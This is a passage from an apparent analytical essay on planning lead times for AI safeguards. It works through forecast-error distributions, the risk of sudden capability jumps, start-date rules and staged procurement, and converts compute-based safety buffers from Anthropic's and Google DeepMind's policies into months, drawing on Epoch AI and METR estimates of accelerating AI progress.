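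The corrected build time in the running example has a median of 15.6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a mean of 16.9 months and an ordinary standard deviation of 7.0. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation gives a 5% chance that the build takes more than 28.5 months, but the lognormal distribution puts that threshold at 30.1 months. The 1% thresholds are much further apart, at 33.3 months for the bell curve and 39.6 for the lognormal. The worst IT projects overran even further than a lognormal distribution would suggest.

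When both dates are uncertain, their late tails partly offset each other. If the errors are independent,

skewness of the gap = (arrival skewness × σ_A³ − build skewness × σ_D³) ÷ σ_gap³

where the σ terms are standard deviations in months. Cubing them means that the wider error usually decides the direction. With a 6-month spread for arrival and 3 months for the build, the gap has a skewness of about +0.5, on the safe side. Planners then need an average gap of about 10.0 months for a 5% chance of being late, instead of the 11.0 that a bell curve gives. With the corrected build the skewness is about −0.4, and the requirement is about 16.0 months instead of 15.2.

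Heavy tails are a separate problem from skew, since extreme misses can be equally common on both sides. Farmer and Lafond found little sign of them in technology costs, but a planner can check how much they would matter. One standard example is Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 6 months:

| Chance of an earlier arrival | Margin, bell curve | Margin, heavy tails |
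|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.9 months | 8.2 months |
| 1% | 14.0 months | 15.7 months |
| 0.1% | 18.5 months | 35.4 months |

At 5% the heavy-tailed margin is shorter, because a few extreme misses account for much of the standard deviation and the rest of the errors are small. Heavy tails are therefore mainly a problem for plans with strict targets. A planner with a short record can also underestimate the spread if the record doesn't yet include an extreme miss.

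### A chance of sudden acceleration

The distribution of arrival dates has a long early tail if progress might suddenly speed up. Suppose forecasters see an 80% chance that progress continues at its current pace and the capability arrives around month 26, and a 20% chance that a new method brings it forward to around month 14. Within each scenario, the arrival date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4 months.

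The mean is 0.8 × 26 + 0.2 × 14 = 23.6 months. The variance has one part from the spread within each scenario and another from the distance between them:

4² + 0.8 × 0.2 × (26 − 14)² = 39.0

The standard deviation is the square root of that, 6.2 months. The mean and standard deviation are close to the running example's 24 and 6. A bell curve with this mean and standard deviation gives a margin of 10.3 months, so the safeguard would have to be ready by month 13.3.

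Almost all arrivals before month 14 come from the fast scenario, which has a 20% probability. A 5% chance overall that the safeguard is late therefore means a 25% chance within that scenario. The fast scenario's 25th percentile is 14 − 0.674 × 4, or month 11.3, which is 12.3 months before the overall mean. A safeguard ready in month 13.3 would be two months too late to meet the 5% limit and would have an 8.7% chance of being late.

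The error is large enough to change a decision. If the safeguard takes 12 months with a standard deviation of 3, the bell curve gives a 4.7% chance of being late, which just meets the target. The two scenarios give 7.1%, which does not.

| Chance of the fast scenario | Ready by, bell curve | Ready by, two scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | month 19.4 | month 19.4 |
| 5% | month 17.5 | month 17.0 |
| 10% | month 15.9 | month 13.9 |
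| 20% | month 13.3 | month 11.3 |
| 30% | month 11.2 | month 10.1 |

The date by which the safeguard should be ready moves most when the chance of a jump rises from 5% to 10%. A planner who accepts a 5% chance of being late can nearly ignore a jump with a 2% chance. Once the chance is clearly above 5%, the safeguard has to be ready in time for some of the cases where the jump happens, and the central forecast hardly matters.

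### Margins that assume no shape

A planner who doesn't trust any particular curve can use a bound that holds for every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. The best known is Cantelli's inequality. If *v* is the margin in standard deviations,

chance of arriving earlier than the margin allows ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + *v*²)

For a 5% chance, *v* is √19, or 4.36. With a 6-month standard deviation, the margin is therefore 26.2 months, which is longer than the 24-month forecast. Even a safeguard that is ready today has a margin of only 24 months, which makes *v* 4 and the bound 1 in 17, or 5.9%. No start date can therefore guarantee the 5% target under this bound.

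Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, proved tighter bounds for distributions about which a little more is known. If the distribution has a single peak, the bound for margins this large is 4/9 of Cantelli's:

| What the planner assumes | Margin for a 5% chance | Ready by |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 9.9 months | month 14.1 |
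| Symmetric with a single peak | 12.6 months | month 11.4 |
| Single peak | 16.9 months | month 7.1 |
| Symmetric | 19.0 months | month 5.0 |
| Nothing about the shape | 26.2 months | Two months ago |

Ion and colleagues also give the distributions that reach each bound. Nobody would make either forecast, which shows how pessimistic the bounds are. Cantelli's bound is reached only if there is a 95% chance of arrival at exactly month 25.4 and a 5% chance of arrival two months in the past. For distributions with a single peak, the worst case has an 85% chance of arrival at exactly month 26.1, with the remaining 15% spread evenly over the 28 months before.

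The single-peak assumption is reasonable for steady progress, but a forecast that combines two scenarios can have two peaks. In the 80/20 example, the second peak is barely visible. If each scenario had a standard deviation of 3 months instead of 4, the second peak would be obvious, and only the weaker Cantelli bound would apply. The assumption can therefore fail when forecasters expect a jump, which is when a planner most needs protection against assuming the wrong distribution shape.

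These bounds also assume that the mean and standard deviation are known, so a short record adds further uncertainty. They are most useful for testing a plan. If the plan still meets its target with a 16.9-month margin, the planner doesn't need to settle the shape of the error distribution. Otherwise, the planner has to consider how likely an early jump is.

### How often AI progress has jumped

The clearest evidence of a change of pace comes from *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Three measures had accelerated: Epoch's index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon and a mathematics index. Two straight lines fitted these three best, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem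 step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and progress was then two to three times as fast as before.

Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its index rose 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 points a year after. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, the trend line for earlier models stood at about 132.6 points. The new line began nearly 5 points higher, which equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Rising 12 points from 132.6 would have taken almost two years on the old trend, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached that level in six and a half months. A forecaster who had extended the old trend would have missed by far more than the 12 months between the scenarios above.

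Epoch found no acceleration on its fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers have focused their training. The finding is therefore more relevant to hacking than to capabilities that depend on slow laboratory work. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so the new growth rate is uncertain.

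The date of the change is uncertain too. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in the index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The estimated size of an acceleration can also depend on the tasks used to measure it. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the estimate for the whole series stayed at about 196. Planners shouldn't expect to recognise a change in the pace of progress quickly.

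Older technologies give a longer record. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives, for sudden jumps. Ten events clearly brought more than a century's worth of progress at once. For example, over a thousand years explosives had improved from about 0.5 to 2 times the power of the same weight of TNT, and nuclear weapons then raised that to about 4,500 times. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but Grace treats that share as an upper limit because the researchers had chosen trends partly for looking jumpy. These jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year.

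That rate is reassuring only about enormous jumps. A 12-month lead time can fail after a jump worth one year of progress, a hundredth of the size Grace counted as large. Grace found no substantial discontinuity in the study's two AI trends, but chess programs were once four years ahead of their trend, and the image-recognition system AlexNet was a few years ahead of its own. Either jump would use up the whole lead time in the running example.

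Grace's finding about changes in growth rate is more useful here. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Reasoning models fit the pattern, with a jump followed by faster growth. A planner who sees a capability jump should therefore move the starting point and also shorten the forecast time for the remaining distance.

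Some jumps were predictable from a different trend. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one first had the range to cross nonstop and did so about four times as fast as the best liner. A dangerous AI capability may similarly need several skills at once, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it and staying undetected. If two are already far advanced, the capability can appear abruptly when the third catches up. A forecaster who tracks each skill separately is more likely to predict this.

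None of this gives a firm probability for the next acceleration. The AI data cover about three and a half years and contain one change of regime. If such changes happen at random at a constant rate, the chance of another within 24 months is 43%, but a rate estimated from a single event could easily be several times too high. Historical trends suggest a much lower probability, though they moved far more slowly than AI.

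AI that speeds up its own development is a possible cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about how to interpret it. Doubling the pace from today would shorten a 26-month forecast to 13 months, close to the fast scenario. But if the recent trend already includes some of that speed-up, counting it again would make the forecast too early.

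In these circumstances, a 20% chance of the fast scenario is a defensible judgment, and a planner can also work with a range. As that chance rises from 10% to 30%, the date by which the safeguard must be ready moves from month 13.9 to month 10.1. The 12-month build with a 3-month spread misses its 5% target once the chance is above about 14%.

### When to use an expert's percentile

A planner can ask forecasters directly for the month before which they see a 5% chance of arrival, instead of calculating an early date from a standard deviation. This is safer when forecasters expect distinct scenarios, or when the record of past errors comes from a period of steady progress. A standard deviation from such a record doesn't account for jumps, however many forecasts it covers. Epoch's forecast for December 3, 2026 shows how lopsided a range can be. Its trend was 168.8 points, with a 90% interval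 from 165.2 to 175.0, so the interval extended 6.2 points towards higher capability, and therefore earlier arrival, but only 3.6 points towards lower capability.

Forecasters have to base the percentile on how the capability could arrive early. If they pick a central date and subtract a customary amount, the result is still a symmetric margin. It helps to ask them separately how likely a sudden acceleration is and when the capability would arrive if one happened.

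Averaging several experts' forecasts can also hide the early tail, because it discards the information about risk in their disagreement. Suppose eight of ten experts expect arrival around month 26 and two expect it around month 14, each with a standard deviation of 4 months. Averaging their means and standard deviations gives a mean of month 23.6 and a standard deviation of 4 months, which puts the 5% date at month 17.0. If the planner instead gives each expert's full distribution equal weight, the chance of arrival before month 17.0 is 16%.

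Experts can also be overconfident, as Cotra found with her January forecast. A record of past percentiles would reveal this, but slowly. To show with 95% confidence that capabilities arrive before an expert's 5% date no more than 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 independent forecasts with no early arrivals. The equivalent test for a 20% date would need 14.

Extrapolating from the 20% date to the 5% date again requires assuming a shape for the distribution. In the 80/20 example, the median is month 24.7 and the 20% date is month 18.6. A bell curve through those two points puts the 5% date at month 12.8, which is still a month and a half too late. Until experts have a long track record, a cautious planner can calculate one date from past errors, ask experts for another, and prepare for whichever is earlier.

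## Deciding when to start work

The lead-time factor also gives a start date. Work on a safeguard has to begin while the forecast arrival is still at least this far away:

latest start = median build time × lead-time factor

For a 5% chance of being late and a log standard deviation of 0.25 on both estimates, the factor is 1.79. Work on a safeguard estimated to take 12 months must therefore start 21.5 months before the capability's forecast arrival. In the running example, the capability is forecast to arrive in 24 months, so the developer has 2.5 months of slack before it has to begin.

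Larger errors quickly use up the slack, and a negative figure means that the start date has already passed:

| Figures used | Factor | Latest start (months ahead) | Slack (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 1.79 | 21.5 | 2.5 |
| Arrival spread of 0.5 | 2.51 | 30.1 | −6.1 |
| Build corrected for overruns | 2.17 | 33.9 | −9.9 |

At a factor of 1.79, cutting a month from the build lets the developer start 1.79 months later. For a similar reason, Shah and colleagues favor safeguards that are quick to build. Dangerous capabilities may come soon, so they want an "anytime" approach, made up mostly of measures that staff can easily add to their current training methods. They accept that this may leave out methods with stronger theoretical guarantees.

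The start date also has to allow time for making the decision. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a paper on early warnings of abrupt climate change, separates the time people need to reach a decision from the time an action needs to take effect. In the running example, if the developer takes two months to approve a budget and assign staff, it has to open the discussion 23.5 months before the capability is forecast to arrive, which is two weeks from now.

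### A fixed ratio or a square root

Multiplying by a fixed factor assumes that the forecast error is proportional to the wait. This is true of errors in the trend, which change short and long waits by the same percentage.

Random shocks partly cancel, so the spread they cause grows only with the square root of the wait. A wait four times as long has twice the spread. The table compares the two cases for builds of known length. In both, forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 months on a 24-month forecast, and there is a 5% chance that the safeguards will be late.

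| Build time | Latest start, shocks only | Latest start, trend error only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9.1 months ahead | 5.1 months ahead |
| 12 months | 21.3 months ahead | 20.4 months ahead |
| 36 months | 50.3 months ahead | 61.1 months ahead |

A developer that measures its error on two-year forecasts and applies the same ratio to a safeguard that takes three months to build would start 5.1 months ahead. If the error comes from shocks, that safeguard has a 22% chance of being late, and applying the ratio to a three-year build would mean starting almost 11 months too early.

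In Farmer and Lafond's formula, shocks account for 71% of the error variance of a two-year forecast based on five years of data. With only one year of data, error in the estimated trend accounts for two thirds of the variance. The current pace of AI progress has a short record, which favors using the fixed ratio for long builds. A cautious planner can calculate the start date both ways and use the earlier one.

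### What waiting buys

Later forecasts are usually more accurate, but waiting for one before spending money uses up lead time faster, on average, than it reduces the margin needed. In the running example, the developer needs a margin of 9.9 months to cover arrival error alone. Each month of waiting reduces this margin by about 0.2 months if the error comes from shocks and 0.4 if it comes from the trend, but uses up a whole month of lead time. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the next forecast could change what the developer does.

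Officials face a similar choice when a hurricane approaches. Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, criticize the usual one-time comparison of costs and losses because it neglects the value of waiting for a better forecast. In *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, they let the decision maker choose again at every six-hour forecast update, and prepare only if

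cost of preparing < chance of a strike × loss if unprepared − value of waiting

Suppose preparing a site for a storm costs $1 million, an unprotected site would lose $10 million, and the chance of a strike is 15%. The expected loss is $1.5 million, so the site should prepare now if it has only one chance to decide. If it can wait six hours and waiting is worth $600,000, subtracting that from the expected loss leaves $900,000. This is less than the cost of preparing, so the site should wait. Preparation costs more as the storm gets closer, which reduces the value of waiting.

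Caution about hurricanes leads to many false alarms. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that if officials accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a strike, at least 76% of evacuations will be unnecessary. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) found that in some regions each six-hour cut in the required lead time can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%.

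The case for waiting is weaker for AI safeguards than for storm relief. Most storms miss any given city, but a capability that forecasters expect will probably arrive eventually, so an early safeguard usually sits idle for a while but isn't wasted. AI forecasts may also improve too late to help. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on disaster logistics, recommends deciding when to dispatch aid based on how forecast accuracy improves as the event approaches, because some forecasts settle early and others only just before landfall. If a capability forecast improves only in the last six months before the capability arrives, a developer who needs 12 months to build the safeguard gains nothing by waiting for a better forecast.

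Economists have studied the same question for factories and other investments that firms cannot undo. McDonald and Siegel found in simulations that a firm may do best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. But a firm whose factory takes years to build can miss years of high demand if it waits. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, shows that uncertainty discourages investment when the construction lag is short. When the lag is long enough, some uncertainty encourages investment, but a great deal discourages it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, for plausible figures, uncertainty makes a firm with a construction lag invest slightly earlier and build a smaller plant. These models maximize profit, not safety, but they show that uncertainty is a poor reason to delay a slow project.

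Waiting makes most sense when an informative result is due soon, the plan has slack and the work would be expensive to undo. Suppose a test in two months will show whether a safeguard should monitor chatbots or agents that work alone. A developer with eight months of slack has time to wait. It could also start now on the more likely design and switch if the test favors the other one. It would normally finish no later that way than by waiting, so waiting would save only money and effort.

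*When to Commit and When to Defer* (2026) formalizes this comparison. A planner can defer a lasting choice if the expected gain from the next piece of information is at least as large as the greatest loss the delay could cause. The planner still has to consider options that will expire in the meantime, such as getting a security feature into the next generation of chips.

A sudden change in the forecast can also make waiting risky. Suppose the developer in the running example waits two months, expecting the forecast to fall from 24 months to 22, but a new training method cuts it to 16. The latest start was 21.5 months ahead, so the developer has missed it by 5.5 months. Starting now leaves a 21% chance that the safeguards will be late. If work had begun two months earlier and the remaining ten months of the build had the same relative error, the chance would be about 9%.

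Such a jump is quite possible, since Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models were worth about nine months of progress at the earlier rate. If the chance of this jump during the wait is 10%, and the developer otherwise starts on the last allowable date, its overall chance of being late is 6.6%. A developer with little slack should therefore start now unless its spread already allows for jumps.

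### Starting in stages

A developer can start parts of a safeguard before committing to the whole. *From trends to optimized forecasts* points out that an action with benefits and no downsides needs no early warning, so people should take it. Few safeguards have no downsides, but some of the work is cheap and useful under almost any forecast, such as writing tests, keeping better access logs and vetting staff. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* tentatively suggests that governments might find some preparations worthwhile whatever their attitude to risk. They could then begin these before agreeing on how likely the danger is.

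Slow parts need an early start even if they are expensive, and defense procurement has long had a way to give them one. The US Department of Defense normally has to budget a weapon's full cost in the year it buys the weapon. An exception called advance procurement lets it order long-lead items, the parts that take longest to make, in earlier years. DoD (2008) tells planners to budget on a "lead-time away" or "need to commit" basis, which means working back from the date they need each item. The current definition, in DFARS's *217.103 Definitions* (2026), also covers labor that has to start early to keep production on schedule.

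Several conditions limit the early commitment. DoD requires long-lead items to cost little compared with the rest of the weapon. The budget must cover at least the termination liability, which is what the government would owe if it cancelled the order. New development programs should plan their production schedules without relying on long-lead purchases, which leaves some flexibility if development runs late. *Long Lead Limitation of Government Liability* (2023), a clause in the Air Force's contracting rules (DAFFARS), caps both the contractor's spending and what the government would owe on cancellation.

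The Navy's Columbia-class submarine program is an example. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the Navy bought the first boat in fiscal year 2021 but had received advance procurement money since 2017. This early funding came to $6.2 billion, or 39% of the boat's estimated cost, which is hard to call "relatively low". The first boat is unusual because its price includes most of the design costs for the class, but the early share was still about a third for the next two boats.

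The submarine fell behind schedule despite early orders. A supplier was due to deliver the turbine generators in November 2021, months before the shipyard needed them, but by 2024 the Navy expected them in early 2025. The Navy's latest estimate is that the whole boat will be 17 months late. The schedule always had little room for delay, and GAO warned that programs that do not analyze schedule risk statistically have a limited understanding of how much spare time they need. A safeguard planner should apply the start rule to each long-lead item, using the supplier's record of delays.

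The running example's 12-month build could have these stages, with invented durations:

| Stage | Work | When to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwork | Tests, access logs, staff vetting | Now |
| Long-lead items, 5 months | Secure servers and outside evaluators, with capped cancellation costs | 21.5 months before forecast arrival |
| Specific build, 7 months | Training the filters, testing and rollout | 12.5 months before forecast arrival, or at an agreed signal |

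The 12.5 months is 7 × 1.79. If the developer orders the long-lead items on the last allowable date and they arrive on time, the capability will then be forecast to be 16.5 months away. The developer could wait up to four months before committing to the specific build. If the arrival error comes from shocks, the latest start is about 15.4 months ahead, so the developer could wait only about one month.

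The developer should state in advance which test result will be the signal to commit. Suppose the threshold is a 64-hour time horizon and the horizon doubles every four months. A model will then be at about 7.3 hours when the threshold is 12.5 months away, so a 7.3-hour result is the signal. If the doubling time shortens to three months, the signal has to move to 3.6 hours, because a model at 7.3 hours would be less than ten months from the threshold.

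Signals from inside a model may come too late to start building a safeguard. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) used an internal change in small language models to predict when a capability would appear, about 15% of the training run in advance. The method raised no false alarms in 33 test cases designed to provoke them, but the paper does not show that it works on the most advanced models. Even if it does, 15% of a three-month training run is about two weeks, which is enough time to pause the run or switch on a finished safeguard, but perhaps not to build one.

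### Reviewing the start date

Reviews should become more frequent as the slack runs out. Between reviews, the passing weeks use up slack and bad news can use up more. If shocks move the forecast as in the earlier table, a planner can find the longest interval, *t* months, that leaves at most a 5% chance of having passed the latest start by the next review:

*t* + 2.0√*t* = slack

| Slack | Longest interval between reviews |
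|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 3 weeks |
| 6 months | 2.7 months |
| 12 months | 6.8 months |
| 24 months | 16 months |

The formula leaves out jumps, so a quarterly review is a sensible minimum even with plenty of slack. The team should also review the date whenever a new model does unexpectedly well, a supplier reports a delay or the design of the safeguard changes. A review can update the forecast, the remaining build time and their spreads without a full round of model testing.

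The clearest sign that a team has missed its start date is that the forecast time until the capability arrives is shorter than the safeguard's build time multiplied by the correction factor for overruns. Other signs are easier to overlook. The project may have formal approval but no staff, a supplier may promise a part later than the build needs it, or the team may be able to keep its readiness date only by shortening the tests or dropping the correction for overruns.

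Missing the latest start date raises the risk of finishing late, gradually at first and then faster. With the original spreads, a 12-month build has a 13% chance of being late if it starts 18 months before the forecast arrival, 26% if it starts 15 months before, and 50% if it starts 12 months before. Each month of delay adds about 2 percentage points just after the latest start date and about 8 as the start approaches 12 months before arrival, so a developer that has missed the date can still avoid much of the added risk by starting immediately.

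## Choosing between calendar time and training compute as the unit

The start rule is measured in months, but AI developers first stated their safety buffers in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A safety buffer is the distance between the point where a warning test triggers and the threshold. Developers measured that distance in effective compute, which adjusts for better methods. If a new technique makes each unit of calculation twice as effective, effective compute doubles without any extra chips. With a 6x buffer, a model that has just triggered the test would need six times as much effective compute to reach the threshold.

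### The 6x buffer and its later history

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic worried about overshooting a threshold because developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take time. It aimed for a 6x buffer in effective compute and committed to testing after every 4x increase, even in the middle of a training run. The buffer was larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during the tests. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. If a model triggered the tests and the security measures were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. For more dangerous levels, it considered testing after every 2x increase.

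In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The tests were meant to trigger a warning before a model came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. Google roughly estimated that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Because the warning buffer equaled the interval between tests, a model that fell just short of triggering a warning could reach the critical level by the next round, which left no allowance for the time testing takes.

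To set a 6x buffer, a developer has to predict how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score, before any dangerous model exists. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that in one domain it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the buffer, because "current techniques aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions". The company judged the risk minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. That smooth improvement may already have been ending, since OpenAI had released the first reasoning model a month earlier.

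Anthropic's new policy doubled the calendar interval to six months. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still used a 4x increase in effective compute as one trigger for a full assessment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier versions matched capability levels with required safeguards and a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite built on a public roadmap of safety goals and on Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all of the company's deployed models. The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps that structure.

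Google's 2026 framework still has adjustable alert thresholds. These can be changed as the pace of progress changes, which makes them more suitable than a fixed multiple of training compute, but outsiders can work out how much warning they give only if the company publishes the distance between each threshold and the dangerous capability.

### Converting a buffer into months

If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, it grows by *g*^(*t*/12) in *t* months. Setting this equal to the buffer and solving for *t* gives

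months = 12 × ln(buffer) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

| Yearly growth in effective compute | 6x buffer lasts | 4x test interval lasts | 1.5x remainder lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 15.5 months | 12.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 10x | 9.3 months | 7.2 months | 2.1 months |
| 20x | 7.2 months | 5.6 months | 1.6 months |

The last column shows the worst case if the developer tests only once per 4x increase in training compute. A model that falls just short of the trigger is slightly more than 6x from the threshold. By the next test, only about 1.5x (6 ÷ 4) remains, which is about two months if compute grows 10x a year. In that time the developer has to finish the tests, decide what to do and switch on the safeguard.

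With steady growth, the three-month tests would catch the model sooner than the 4x tests. At 10x a year, effective compute grows by only 1.8x in three months, which leaves a buffer of more than six months. The 4x tests matter when a developer makes a large jump in a single training run. If a run lasts five months and, at a steady rate, uses ten times the effective compute of the last model tested, it passes 4x after two months and 6x after three, so the worst case leaves one month. The yearly rate doesn't show this because it averages over the gaps between large runs.

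If tests are six months apart and training compute grows 10x a year, a 6x buffer has 3.3 months left at the end of the interval. At 20x a year, it has 1.2 months left. Above 36x a year, the buffer can run out before the next test.

A 6x buffer is also too short for building most safeguards. If training compute grows 10x a year, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build needs a 10x buffer, even with no margin for error. The developer in the running example has to start 21.5 months before the forecast arrival, which corresponds to a 62x buffer. A 6x buffer is better suited to switching on a finished safeguard or pausing a training run, which is how Anthropic originally planned to use it.

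Public evidence does not settle which row of the table applies today. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms, and companies keep both figures largely secret. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* uses Anthropic's total supply of computing power to guess that the company trained its Mythos model with about 10^27 operations, but its author found no reliable estimates for recent models. An outside planner therefore has to try several growth rates, while a developer can use its own records.

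### What each unit leaves out

When training speeds up, effective compute is a better measure than calendar time of how close a developer is to a dangerous capability. If the developer brings its next large run forward by six months, an earlier forecast of when it will reach the capability threshold will be too late. The threshold is still the same multiple of effective compute away, and the test due after the next 4x increase in effective compute also comes earlier.

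The weakness of effective compute is how developers measure it. Anthropic's 2023 definition covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as in the main training run, but its example of a measure was a model's loss on a test set, which is how badly the model predicts unseen text. A model can become much better at long tasks through reinforcement learning, or by spending more computation on each answer, without predicting text any better. This is presumably why both companies added a three-month test.

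A sudden jump in capability can use up most of a safety buffer measured in training compute. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on top of a faster trend. Suppose a similar jump equals nine months of progress when compute grows 10x a year. That is equivalent to a 5.6x increase in compute, which would use up almost all of a 6x buffer, and the jump might barely show up in a measure based on how well models predict text.

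A developer can fix this by inferring effective compute from a broad set of capability tests. But the unit is then a test score, which depends on the tests the developer picks. The score also measures general ability, whereas a threshold concerns one dangerous skill. Extra training on hacking tasks could bring a model much closer to a cyber threshold while barely changing its score.

Months are a practical unit because everyone involved in building a safeguard already uses them. A security team orders servers with a delivery date, auditors watch controls for a set period, and legislatures schedule votes by date rather than by 4x increases in compute. Anyone can also count months without access to a company's secrets. But when the pace of AI progress changes, the same number of months covers a different amount of progress, and counting months does not reveal the change.

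### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

Such a change seems to have happened at Anthropic. In an assessment published in November 2026, METR concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

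Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

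Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged, could explain the data from public models alone. That explanation is hard to sustain once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. The difference matters for setting a lead time because a single jump brings every forecast forward by the same number of months, whereas a doubled pace halves the wait for each capability.

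Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. The published index supports some acceleration, but the case for a full doubling depends heavily on METR's judgment of material that outsiders can't check. METR took no payment and had unusually good access, so its judgment deserves considerable weight. But that judgment covers only one company and tasks with clear specifications, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on more and more of its benchmarks.

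METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. A buffer stated in raw training compute would therefore not have reflected the change. Suppose training compute grows 4x a year and better algorithms contribute another 4x, for a total of 16x. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, or 16 × 16 = 256x. If training compute still grows 4x, algorithms have to contribute 64x, which is three times their old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates that this rate would be 2.5 to 3 times the old one.

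The next table applies METR's range to the running example, assuming that forecasters based the 24 months on the old pace and that the build still takes 12 months. The chances come from the lognormal formula with the original spreads, and the last column assumes that effective compute was growing 10x a year before the change.

| New pace, relative to old | Months until arrival | Lead time if work starts today | Chance of being late | 6x buffer lasts |
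|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12 months | 2.5% | 9.3 months |
| 1.3 | 18.5 | 6.5 months | 11% | 7.2 months |
| 2 | 12 | None | 50% | 4.7 months |
| 3 | 8 | −4 months | 87% | 3.1 months |

If the pace doubled, keeping 9.3 months of warning would require a 36x compute buffer. A forecast that already uses recent data, such as METR's latest time-horizon trend, needs only part of this correction.

The pace may not stay constant either. Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up research further, but also that new ideas become harder to find, so AI has to help more and more just to sustain the present rate. If the pace doubled smoothly every *h* months, a wait of *L* months at today's pace would shrink to

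(*h* ÷ ln 2) × ln(1 + *L* × ln 2 ÷ *h*)

With a doubling every 12 months, a 24-month wait becomes 15 months.

Measuring the change even this roughly took about a year of data. If the pace did double in October 2025, a threshold forecast at that time to be 24 months away at the old pace would have arrived in October 2026, before METR published its estimate.

Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to date a change in the pace of AI progress. Models meet one of its thresholds when the company sees, or expects to see, overall capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version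 and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Allowing for expected progress is sensible, because a company that waited for a measured doubling would act months late. But it makes the crossing date depend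 on when managers are willing to make the judgment, so predictions of that date would be hard to score.

### A rule that uses both units

A planner can use both units by starting work on whichever of two dates comes first:

- the date when the forecast arrival is only the build time × the lead-time factor away
- the date when a model comes within the matching distance in effective compute

The second is a conversion of the first:

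distance = (yearly growth)^(latest start in months ÷ 12)

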